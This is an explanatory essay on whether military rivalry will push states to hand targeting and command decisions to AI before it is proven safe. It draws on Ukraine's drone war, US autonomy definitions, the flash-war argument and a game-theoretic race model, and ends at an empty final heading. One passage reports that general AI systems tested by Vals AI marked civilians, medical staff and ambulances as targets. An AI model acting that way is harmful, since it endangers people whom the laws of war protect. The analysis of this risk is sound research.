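# Whether military competition will push states to hand decisions to AI before it is safe

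## What it means to hand a military decision to AI too early

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance images, propose targets, steer drones and plan operations. Each use moves part of a decision from a person to a machine. For more than a decade, researchers, officers and officials have disagreed about whether a government that fears falling behind its rivals will let machines make military decisions before anyone knows that they do it well enough. The disagreement is hard to follow without definitions, because terms such as "autonomous", "human judgment" and "arms race" mean different things to lawyers, engineers and campaigners.

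### One strike, and who does what

In Ukraine, it takes three to six people to strike an enemy truck with a small explosive drone, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. A pilot flies the drone, an operator watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the charge, and a commander decides whether to attack. Together they find an object, identify it as a military truck, choose it over other possible targets, approve the attack, fire (here, by flying the drone into the truck) and assess the damage. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain.

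Software can already do much of the work that goes into a military decision. Automatic target recognition and navigation aids are routine in Ukraine, according to CSIS, and a Ukrainian program called Delta merges feeds from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors into one picture of the battlefield. It is less clear how far any army has gone towards removing people altogether. In February 2025 Russia began to use the V2U, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack. It can reportedly perceive, select and hit a target with no operator involved, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. CSIS is inconsistent. It says in one passage that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has only come closest, but in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Neither source gives an error rate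 for the V2U.

Delegation means letting a machine's output settle a military decision. It can happen formally, when a commander authorises a weapon to pick its own targets. It can also happen in practice, when a person still gives the final approval but has neither the time nor the means to check the output. Even when people could check a machine's output, they tend to accept it without checking enough, which psychologists call automation bias.

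### The American definitions

The most widely quoted definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders a further update. The 2023 text defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Some autonomous weapons are supervised, meaning that an operator watches and can stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

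The directive's glossary does not define decision support, which is software that proposes targets or courses of action for a person to approve. The table shows how the strike on the truck would proceed under each arrangement.

| Step | Decision support | Semi-autonomous weapon | Supervised autonomy | Autonomous weapon, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and identify | Software | Person or machine | Machine | Machine |
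| Choose the target | Software proposes, person picks | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Approve the attack | Person | Person | No approval needed; operator can stop it | No approval after activation |
| Fire | Person gives the order | Machine may time and guide the shot | Machine | Machine |
| Assess | Either | Either | Either | Either |

The Department of Defense classes a weapon as semi-autonomous so long as an operator selects the target or group of targets, even if the weapon itself finds, tracks, identifies and prioritises potential targets, decides when to fire and steers itself in. The group must be a particular one, such as a given formation of enemy tanks, rather than any tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a case that this wording does not resolve. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered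 by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it is uncertain whether a person chose those targets.

Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act, not only on its engineering. The Altius drone, from the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself, and the company markets it as supervised by an operator. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each attack, which is closer to semi-autonomous use. Under pressure from a rival, a state that already owns such drones could therefore delegate more by changing a rule, without building a new weapon.

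### Why "human judgment" does not mean a person approves each shot

American policy allows weapons to kill autonomously, although people often read one sentence of it as a ban. That sentence requires designers of these weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. For example, a commander might study a stretch of sea, judge that only enemy warships are in it, and release munitions that will search it for an hour. The commander would have exercised judgment over the use of force, even though nobody would look at any particular ship before a munition hit it.

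The word "appropriate" is deliberately loose. A 2018 US government white paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), calls it a flexible term because no single level of human judgement suits every weapon, function and kind of war. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* recounts how American diplomats have defended this flexibility at the international talks on autonomous weapons against states that want a binding requirement of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". When the Pentagon released the 2023 text, Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible for it, told reporters, including Breaking Defense, that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system."

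So the United States could let AI choose targets without breaking its stated policy. The obstacles are tests, senior approvals, and commanders' reluctance to trust a weapon they cannot predict.

### Targeting and command

The decisions discussed so far concern targeting, meaning which object to attack and with what. Command covers the higher-level decisions about where, when and whether to fight. Here AI is used mostly for decision support, such as software that compares possible plans of attack for a general. The directive covers weapon systems, and much of this software is either outside its scope or not clearly within it. According to Just Security, it is unclear how the Pentagon's categories would apply to what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out multi-step actions.

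The boundary between the two is also moving. Software that assigns hundreds of drones to targets across a front does work that a headquarters used to do. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include such software, because the software makes the lethal choice and the drone only carries it out. Doctrine, the official teaching on how a force fights, is changing too. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, reports from documents seen by Bloomberg that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets.

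The distinction is still worth keeping because one kind of decision is easier to test than the other. An army at war carries out thousands of strikes and can count the mistakes. Few leaders ever decide whether to answer an ambiguous attack, and no one can rerun the crisis to see whether the other choice was better. An error in command can also start or widen a war. The gravest form of delegation here is predelegation, in which leaders give subordinates or machines advance authority to use weapons if set conditions arise.

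### What would count as safe, and what as too early

No weapon is free of error, so a workable definition of "safe" has to allow for some. A system is safe in this sense if somebody has measured how often it errs in realistic conditions, if it fails in ways its users can foresee, for example by breaking off the attack, and if a person has the time, information and means to intervene. The Department of Defense has similar requirements. Its weapons must work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", and must end an attack or ask the operator for input if they cannot keep within the intended time and area. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum uses a shorter formula, "robust, steerable, controllable".

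Targeting software that performs well on a test range can be wrong far more often in the field, where real targets may be a smaller share of what it sees. For example, software might recognise 95 of every 100 missile launchers and mistake 5 of every 100 civilian trucks for launchers. On a test range with 500 of each, it would flag 475 launchers and 25 trucks, so 5 percent of its proposals would be wrong. In a district with 20 launchers and 980 trucks, the same software would flag 19 launchers and 49 trucks, so 72 percent of its proposals would be wrong. An enemy who disguised launchers as trucks would make the results worse. Operational testing is therefore important. It means trials of the complete system with real users, in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts.

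A state chooses how low the error rate must be. The Department of Defense explains in its glossary that minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and a government may accept more of them when it is frightened. Premature delegation can therefore be defined as handing over a decision before testing has shown that the system meets the standard the state would demand if it had no rival.

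An autonomous weapon is not necessarily premature by this definition. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for radar transmitters and attacks them without human approval, and whether it came too early depends on what its testers knew about that narrow task. A targeting program that nobody has tested in the field can be premature even if an officer approves every strike. Premature delegation is not always foolish, since a state under attack may have good reason to accept a poor weapon over none. The definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe the standard a state would have set without a rival. The usable evidence is indirect and consists of standards the state wrote down in calmer times, tests it planned and then skipped, and waivers it granted.

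### Competitive pressure, and whether this is an arms race

Competitive pressure is the loss a state expects, or only fears, from holding back while a rival goes ahead. American officials have expressed it openly. The Congressional Research Service sums up their statements as saying that the United States may be "compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. In 2016, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked what the country should do if its rivals let machines decide and the machines turned out to be faster, "even if they're bad".

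Work's question describes a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival less safe and prompt a response. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its best-known formulation in 1978. Charles Glaser, also a political scientist, later pointed out that making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, since it may deter an attack. It does harm when the rival's response leaves both sides where they began or worse off.

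In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre (2021), a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, disputes the common description of the present rivalry as an AI arms race. He notes that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and then applies a test that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under this test, an arms race occurs when two or more states of roughly comparable strength raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation and growth typical of an arms race at above 10 percent, sometimes 20 to 25. The United States and China arguably fit as a pair, but the spending did not fit the test. Bloomberg Government had counted about $5 billion of American military research and development on AI in fiscal year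 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of a defence budget of over $700 billion.

That 0.7 percent figure is now badly out of date. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon office that leads the push for drones and autonomy, started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, according to CSIS. On 30 September 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). $54 billion would be about 7.5 percent of a budget the size of 2020's. The total budget would have to reach about $7.7 trillion for that sum to be only 0.7 percent of it.

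The comparison is rough because the $54 billion is a request, it pays for autonomy in general rather than for AI research, and some of it may replace purchases that the services would have made anyway. Still, Scharre's inference that AI spending was far too small to push a defence budget into abnormal growth no longer holds for the United States. If the whole sum were new money added to a budget the size of 2020's, it alone would exceed what Wallace counts as normal growth for a year. This does not establish that the label fits, because Wallace's test also requires a second state's spending to jump in response.

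Whether the competition counts as an "arms race" matters less than the dispute over the term suggests. Scharre expects states to cut corners anyway, because they may believe a rival will field a system first, whatever the level of spending. Armed forces also tolerate more accidents than most civilian organizations would. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, nearly 32 percent of all deaths in the force. Slow programs can cut corners too. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first idea to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

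Scharre's most telling case is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Its managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, and in April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, and the account mentions no foreign competitor. The case is good evidence that armed forces skip tests under schedule pressure. It is reasonable to infer that pressure from a rival would have the same effect, but the case does not show this. More recently, while Hegseth was urging speed, officials told a congressional watchdog that the Pentagon's AI projects do not always closely follow its own AI guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). This evidence does not show how much competition with China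 or Russia contributed to the lapse.

People disagree about whether military competition will push states to delegate decisions to AI too early. Some expect it to, because states that keep people in the chain of decision will lose to those that don't, so even careful states will follow the least careful. Others expect military organisations to resist, because commanders want weapons they can trust and because adoption capacity, a military's ability to pay for an innovation and reorganise around it, is scarce. A third group thinks delay is the greater danger. CSIS argues that "[i]ndefinite caution is not a neutral posture," because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine and the United States cannot match this by deliberating. It proposes experimenting with autonomy in American exercises now, before a war forces the decision.

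## How speed, jamming and numbers make human control costly

Whether rivals push each other into handing decisions to AI too early depends partly on how much of a military disadvantage it is to keep a person in control. If approving each attack caused no disadvantage, a state could be careful even against a reckless enemy. The disadvantage grows when weapons arrive faster than people can react, when jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, and when drones outnumber the people available to fly them. Ukraine is the best place to look for the effects, because both armies there have faced jamming and mass drone attacks for years and lose soldiers when they respond too slowly.

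### Speed

A missile that skims the waves stays below a ship's horizon until it is close. The distance in kilometres at which the ship's radar can first detect it is roughly 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the radar's and missile's heights in metres. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile flying at 5 metres, that is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers this distance in about 92 seconds, and one travelling at 900 metres per second covers it in about 31 seconds.

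If the crew take 30 seconds to notice the missile, judge it hostile and approve a shot, the slower missile is still almost 19 km away, which leaves about a minute for an interceptor to meet it. The faster one is some 600 metres away and hits in less than a second, so requiring a person to approve each shot leaves no time to intercept it.

Countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s, Paul Scharre said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. On an American warship, the crew can switch on a mode that finds and shoots down incoming threats by itself. Crews have seldom used such modes in combat, so there is little evidence of how well they work, and that evidence includes friendly-fire accidents with the Patriot missile in 2003.

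Cheap drones have brought the same problem to land. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* argues that when drones attack in large numbers, making a person approve every interception can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second under preset rules.

Delegation is easiest to justify in air defence, because the weapon protects a ship or a fixed place, the crew choose when to switch it on, and few harmless objects approach at 900 metres per second. Attackers usually have more time. An operator targeting a truck on a supply road does not have to decide within 31 seconds, and speed matters mostly because of delays in the radio link. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, puts the delay at two to three seconds. In that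 time a truck doing 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres.

### Jamming

The most common Ukrainian attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by live video from its camera. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio. A jammer broadcasts strong noise on the same frequencies, so the drone stops responding. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS, and use larger jammers to disrupt wider areas. Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones too, and hills and buildings can also block the signal. A drone that loses its signal fails unless it can finish the attack by itself.

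Terminal guidance lets a drone finish its attack even if jamming cuts the link, because the pilot picks the target and software flies the last stretch. With the VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, the pilot flies the drone to the area and searches the video for a target. If jamming begins on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through the jamming. After confirming a target by eye, the pilot locks on to it and the software steers the drone in. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the drone's course towards thinner armour. Ukrainian software can typically recognise targets from about a kilometre away in combat, so a drone can lock on well before it enters the 300-metre zone around a portable jammer.

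According to CSIS, drones succeed 10 to 20 percent of the time under manual control and 70 to 80 percent of the time with this guidance. Crews that once needed eight or nine drones per target can often manage with one or two. These figures are consistent, since a crew needs about eight drones per hit on average at a 12 percent hit rate and 1.3 at 75 percent.

The size of the gain is uncertain because the figures come from interviews, not from a trial in which similar crews flew both kinds of drone at similar targets. Highly skilled pilots reportedly succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without guidance, so guidance would multiply their success rate by 1.4 to 2.7. A hit also means landing within what crews call a reasonable radius, so the drone will probably strike the tank but may miss its weakest point.

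Even the smaller improvement is worth the money. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for $50 to $100, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. If a drone cost, say, $500, a $100 module would raise its price by a fifth. If the module also raised the hit rate from 15 to 75 percent, the cost per hit would fall from about $3,300 to $800. Some hits may be impossible without it. According to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that there was "absolutely no way" an unguided drone would have reached an apparent tank about 20 km away.

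Pilots can keep control of drones despite jamming. Russia was the first to use large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise cannot affect. It has also turned to mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals, according to The Strategist. But a cable limits how far a drone can fly, and a mesh network needs other drones within reach. Drones sent far behind the front are therefore probably the most likely to be lost to jamming unless they can operate autonomously.

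Terminal guidance on its own delegates little. Under the American definitions, the weapon is semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the target. But the pilot may lose the chance to reconsider. At 100 km/h, a drone takes 36 seconds to fly a kilometre, and without a link, nobody can call it off if an ambulance pulls up beside the target.

### Numbers

Terminal guidance relieves the pilot only at the end of the flight. If each drone still needs a pilot until then, an army with 1,000 pilots can attack with at most 1,000 drones at a time, however many its factories build. Drone crews in Ukraine usually have three to six people, so flying 1,000 drones at once would take 3,000 to 6,000 soldiers. Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia, and CSIS found that Ukrainian commanders see replacing people with machines in direct combat as a matter of survival.

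Drones that fly themselves would not remove the limit if a person still had to approve each attack. At 30 seconds per approval, 1,000 attacks would take one person more than eight hours. A hundred operators could finish in five minutes, but each would have to approve ten attacks in a row without a pause, and could easily start approving them without properly checking.

Scharre points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that armies divide themselves into squads, platoons and companies because no commander can direct 10,000 soldiers individually. A drone swarm, whose members share information and divide up the work among themselves, would not need those layers. It could attack from several directions at once and adjust faster than a human staff. An army that had humans direct each drone would lose most of that advantage.

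So far Ukraine has mostly added machines and kept the operators. In December 2024 it attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered the robots remotely. In 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that unmanned systems had captured a position by themselves, and that ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in three months. The Decoder cautions that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous". Partial autonomy eases the shortage of pilots because soldiers can learn to use guided drones in 30 minutes to a day.

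### How far autonomy had spread by late 2026

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million it built that year. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 drone purchases to have AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025). In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, described an active race between Russia and Ukraine but found that neither was yet using AI drones at scale (Stepanenko, 2025, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*).

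That assessment is out of date for Ukraine. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI targeting reached FPV drones on a large scale from 2025 and longer-range drones from 2026, and that it largely solved the jamming problem. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Ukraine fired over 10,000 Hornets, an American-made model with a range of more than 200 km, in three months, or about 110 a day. Most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The figure comes from a single unnamed defence source, but if it is right, Ukraine used as many of this one model in a summer as all the AI drones it set out to buy in 2024. Neither article gives the share of all Ukrainian drones that use AI, so it is unclear whether Ukraine reached Bondar's estimate of half.

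The Hornet is as hard to classify as Anduril's Altius. Rozouvan cites a reference work that says the Hornet's tracking system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. RSIS (2026), from a school of international studies in Singapore, says drones of this class home in "semi-autonomously" and cost thousands of dollars each. The Hornet works as terminal guidance with a longer reach if an operator confirms every target, but it is an autonomous weapon if the crew send it to a road and it picks a truck. Neither source reports how often crews use it each way.

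On the Russian side, the evidence is better about one weapon, the V2U drone, than about quantities. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) concludes that Russia has "likely" used the V2U in combat as a fully autonomous weapon. Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted V2Us found no parts that would let an operator control them, but did find a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. The drones also flew through jammed areas, chose targets independently and appeared to coordinate using visual markings. The missing radio is strong evidence that nobody steered the drones, but weaker evidence of how they chose targets, which observers have to infer from the drones' behaviour.

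When CSIS did its interviews, before the large expansion of 2025 and 2026, people in Ukraine still decided whether to attack and could override the software as long as the link held. Rozouvan relays a September 2026 claim by a Russian security source, quoted by the state news agency Tass, that most Ukrainian drones now follow pre-programmed routes, while people still control some of those sent against high-value targets. A hostile government's news agency is a weak source, but the pattern would make sense because a mistake matters more when the target is valuable. Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026).

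### Whether reliability, cost or choice holds back full autonomy

Cost explains little, because engineers build these systems from cheap chips and freely available software. Russia does the same even under sanctions. Of the 705 AI-related components that Bondar identified in Russian drones, more than half came from American companies, and most were ordinary commercial electronics.

Poor reliability explains more of why full autonomy was absent from Ukraine. CSIS named immature technology as the main reason, citing sensors that fail in bad weather and trouble with fast or camouflaged targets. Manufacturers said the VGI-9 could strike vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h. But Bohdan, a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled vehicles on uneven ground badly. Finding a target is also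 harder than tracking one that a pilot has already selected, because the software has to distinguish military trucks from civilian ones.

Since 2021 the Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms in which one operator sets the mission and the drones divide up the work. Bondar found no evidence that it had fielded them, and her Ukrainian military contacts had not seen them. Because Russia readily sends half-finished weapons into combat, she infers from the swarms' absence that they never got beyond the concept stage. The obstacle was technical rather than a choice to keep humans in control, and military pressure would not have removed it quickly.

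Russia kept developing and using its V2U drone despite civilian casualties, so imperfect reliability did not stop a government that was willing to accept the errors. Some Ukrainian engineers have been working towards the same capability. The company ZIR told CSIS that it was developing a drone that could fly, find targets and attack them by itself, using software partly designed to search a set zone without communication. If Ukraine has been slower to use such weapons, this is probably partly by choice, because many of its drones fly over occupied Ukrainian towns and it depends on foreign governments that would object to careless killing.

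Terminal guidance may have reduced the pressure to automate further. If it raises the hit rate from 15 to 75 percent, a perfect machine could add only another 25 percentage points. The remaining pressure comes from the shortage of operators and the difficulty of keeping a link over long distances, which both matter more as attacks grow larger and reach deeper. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will eventually remove humans from targeting completely. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider a related danger, that wars will lead states to deploy advanced AI they cannot reliably control, and call it "plausible but highly conditional". It depends on how much performance a state gives up for safety, and on whether the gain in speed outweighs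 the military's preference for predictable weapons. The same two conditions apply to drones, and Russia and Ukraine appear to weigh them differently.

### The flash-war argument

Scharre worries more about what happens when both sides automate. Share-trading algorithms act within milliseconds and have been part of "flash crashes", in which prices collapse before anyone can intervene. In a "flash war", the military equivalent, machines would react to each other and escalate a conflict faster than people could stop it.

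During a crisis, two rival fleets might be close together, each with software that answers an attack without waiting for orders. If one fleet's software mistook a stray drone for an attacker and shot it down, the other's would treat this as an attack and fire at the ship responsible, which would fire back. If each exchange took five seconds and an officer needed a minute to work out what was happening, there would be twelve exchanges before anyone gave an order. Both programs may have followed their rules throughout. The danger comes from how the two programs interact, so testing one alone would not reveal it, and the rival's rules are secret.

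Stock exchanges limit the damage with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. Buyers and sellers accept the exchange's authority. Scharre sees no equivalent in war, where nobody has the authority to halt both sides, and he doubts that a limit on the speed of warfare would work in practice. Each side also has a reason to speed up if the other does, which worried Robert Work.

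A weakness of the analogy is that weapons take time to travel. A missile moving at 900 metres per second takes nearly four minutes to fly 200 km, and a drone at 150 km/h takes 80 minutes. At that distance, people would have some time after the first launches to prevent more, though perhaps not to recall weapons already in the air. The argument is stronger for forces that are very close together, and for jamming and cyberattacks, which take effect almost at once.

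No flash war has happened, so there is no direct evidence either way. The war in Ukraine doesn't test the risk, because the two sides were already fighting a full-scale war when they adopted AI drones. Scharre himself expects large-scale machine warfare to take several decades. Still, Kempkey and colleagues argue that Cold War proxy conflicts never led to a great-power war partly because decisions took hours, and they warn that AI could shorten that time.

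### Which decisions speed helps

Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of AI, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that greater reliance on AI makes people more important in war. They question the assumption that AI will replace people and thereby speed up war. They start by distinguishing prediction, which is filling in missing information from the information one has, from judgment, which is deciding what matters and how much. In an example from The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a machine can estimate the chance of rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella.

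Machine learning has made prediction easier. That raises demand for what people use with predictions, just as cheaper bread raises demand for butter. Good data and clear judgment therefore become more valuable, and both tend to be scarce in war. A military can automate a decision well if someone can say in advance exactly what to do in each case and if there are enough reliable data to tell the cases apart. An earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), sorts military tasks by these two conditions.

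| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear judgment | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

This explains much of what has happened in Ukraine. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, identifies drones by their sound and reports them within 12 seconds. The task is simple and there is plenty of engine noise to learn from. Its makers put the false-alarm rate at 1.6 percent. Terminal guidance works for a similar reason, since the pilot has already chosen the target when the software takes over. Defending a ship against missiles also has a clear aim, but real attacks are rare, so combat data are scarce. A drone that searches for its own targets belongs in the top right of the table. The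 instruction to attack military trucks may be clear, but the enemy hides and disguises them.

The enemy's reaction is central to the argument. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever adversary to change any problem that AI becomes good at solving. War on the Rocks (2026) describes Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real weapons, and the side that fell for them lost about half its forces. Few details of the exercises have been published. Ukrainian developers say their software can recognize decoys that fool the human eye, but they have to keep retraining it on new footage as Russian methods change.

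For this reason, Goldfarb and Lindsay think that AI could make wars longer and less decisive. An opponent who cannot win a fast exchange will avoid one, and will instead spread disinformation or place forces where any attack would be morally controversial. Lindsay (2023) adds that automation depends on orderly institutions, so it may suit long, limited conflicts better than sudden, decisive ones. The war in Ukraine is at least consistent with this, since AI-guided drones have spread there without ending it quickly.

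If they are right, a faster machine helps to stop a missile or follow a truck, but does little to help a government decide whether a skirmish is worth a war. This partly answers the flash-war argument, because a state gains little by automating the decisions most likely to cause escalation. The two fleets in the example, however, had automated only their own defence, where speed helps most.

Both joint papers also predate today's general-purpose AI systems, which cope with unfamiliar problems much better than the narrow systems of 2020, so some tasks may have moved towards the machine's side of the table. Identifying people whom the laws of war protect does not yet seem to be one of them. In November 2026 the American company Vals AI found that leading systems had marked civilians, medical staff and ambulances as targets, according to Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026). The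 published comparison covers 14 general AI systems and one artificial image, and does not include the small programs that run on drones.

A more serious gap is that Goldfarb and Lindsay explain where automation performs well, but states may also adopt it where it performs badly. A commander who expects to lose eight or nine of every ten piloted drones will compare an autonomous drone with that loss rate rather than with a careful human decision. By that standard, a weapon that often picks the wrong truck can still look like an improvement, especially to a government that cares little about the people in it.

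## When a rational state would use a weapon it knows is unsafe

Political scientists and economists have used game theory to work out when a government that understands the risk would still field a class of weapons that might cause a disaster. Their models show that this can happen without a foolish or reckless leader, and which circumstances make it more likely. They don't measure how often governments do this.

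### Two states and a technology they half understand

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes two hypothetical states racing to make a new technology work first, which would give the winner a decisive military or political advantage. Its examples of risky technology include swarms of fully autonomous drones and software that wrongly warns leaders of an imminent attack. The paper is marked as a preliminary draft, and no journal seems to have published it, since papers from July and September 2026 still cite the 2022 version.

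In the model, a state's understanding of the technology has three levels, and after each round it has a fixed chance of rising by one. Each state can see the other's level, and both choose their actions at the same time. A state at level 1 can wait or deploy a weak version of the technology, which is at the limit of its knowledge. A state at level 2 understands the weak version fairly well and can also deploy a strong version, which is at the limit of its knowledge. At level 3 the technology works every time and cannot cause a disaster, so a state that gets there alone wins.

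A deployment below level 3 can win the competition, cause a disaster that hurts both states, or fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. The chance of disaster is δ0 for a version at the limit of a state's knowledge and a smaller δ1 for a version one level below it. The chance of harmless failure is σ1 for the weak version and a smaller σ2 for the strong one.

Winning is worth 0 to a state, losing to the rival is worth −e, and a disaster is worth −1 to each state. The value e, called "enmity", lies between 0 and 1. If e is 0.3, losing is 30 percent as bad as a disaster. The United States would presumably put e close to 0 if Britain were ahead, and much higher if Russia were. Because e is below 1, both states would always rather lose than suffer a disaster.

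### Working out the choice

A simplified version with a single round shows why a state might still risk it. Suppose that a state at level 2 has one chance to act, that the rival wins if it fails, and that the rival's victory carries no risk of disaster. The expected payoffs are then:

- waiting: −e
- weak version: −δ1 − eσ1
- strong version: −δ0 − eσ2

The strong version is better than the weak one when e is greater than (δ0 − δ1)/(σ1 − σ2), which is the extra risk of disaster divided by the reduction in the risk of failure. Suppose the strong version has a 20 percent chance of disaster and a 5 percent chance of failure, and the weak version has a 5 percent chance of disaster and a 50 percent chance of failure. The threshold is then 0.15/0.45, or one third.

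| Enmity (e) | Wait | Weak version | Strong version | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.075 | −0.2025 | Wait |
| 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.215 | Weak version |
| 0.6 | −0.60 | −0.35 | −0.23 | Strong version |

At an enmity of 0.6, the state knowingly accepts a one-in-five chance of an outcome it considers worse than defeat, because the strong version cuts its chance of losing to the rival from 50 percent to 5 percent. Without a rival, it would lose nothing by waiting until it had mastered the technology. If the technology makes military decisions, the government is delegating them prematurely even though it has made no mistake.

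The single round makes waiting look worse than it is, because in the full model a state that waits may learn enough to win safely. With the same numbers, both states can wait until one of them reaches level 3 if e is 0.2 or less, whereas in the single round waiting is best only if e is below 0.1.

### How a safer weapon can make the race more dangerous

Stafford and colleagues worked through a case with e at 0.3, one state at level 2 and the other at level 1, and a 25 percent chance of rising a level each round. They kept the other numbers as above and varied only δ0, the chance of disaster at the limit of a state's knowledge. Where the model allowed several stable outcomes, they used the least dangerous one.

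If δ0 is below about 17 percent, both states deploy the most powerful version they have, whether they are ahead, behind or level. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard waits and the leader uses the weak version, although both would use the strong version if the laggard caught up. Above about 20 percent, both wait, and if the laggard catches up, they use only the weak version. The single-round formula is fairly accurate here, putting the switch at 18.5 percent.

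The chance that the race ends in disaster therefore falls in steps as the technology gets more dangerous. It is about 18 percent just below the lower threshold, 9 percent between the two thresholds, and a little under 4 percent above the upper one. If engineers cut δ0 from 22 percent to 16 percent, the total risk would rise from under 4 percent to about 17 percent. Even if they made the strong version as safe as the weak one, at 5 percent, the total risk would be about 5 percent, because both states would use it freely.

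Risk compensation, the tendency to behave more boldly when an act becomes safer, suggests that a modest improvement in the reliability of autonomous weapons could do harm if it persuaded cautious governments to field them. Stafford and colleagues think researchers might sometimes do better to delay sharing small safety advances until they add up to a large one, or to work on making less powerful systems safer.

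The risk compensation argument is weaker between bitter enemies. States that already use their most dangerous weapons cannot become much bolder, so making those weapons safer reduces the total risk. Better target recognition is therefore more likely to save lives in a war where both sides have already fielded autonomous drones than in a tense peace where neither has. The argument also doesn't apply to testing, because a test only measures the danger. If a test shows that a weapon is riskier than its owner thought, the owner should become more cautious.

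### Why a capable laggard takes the most risk

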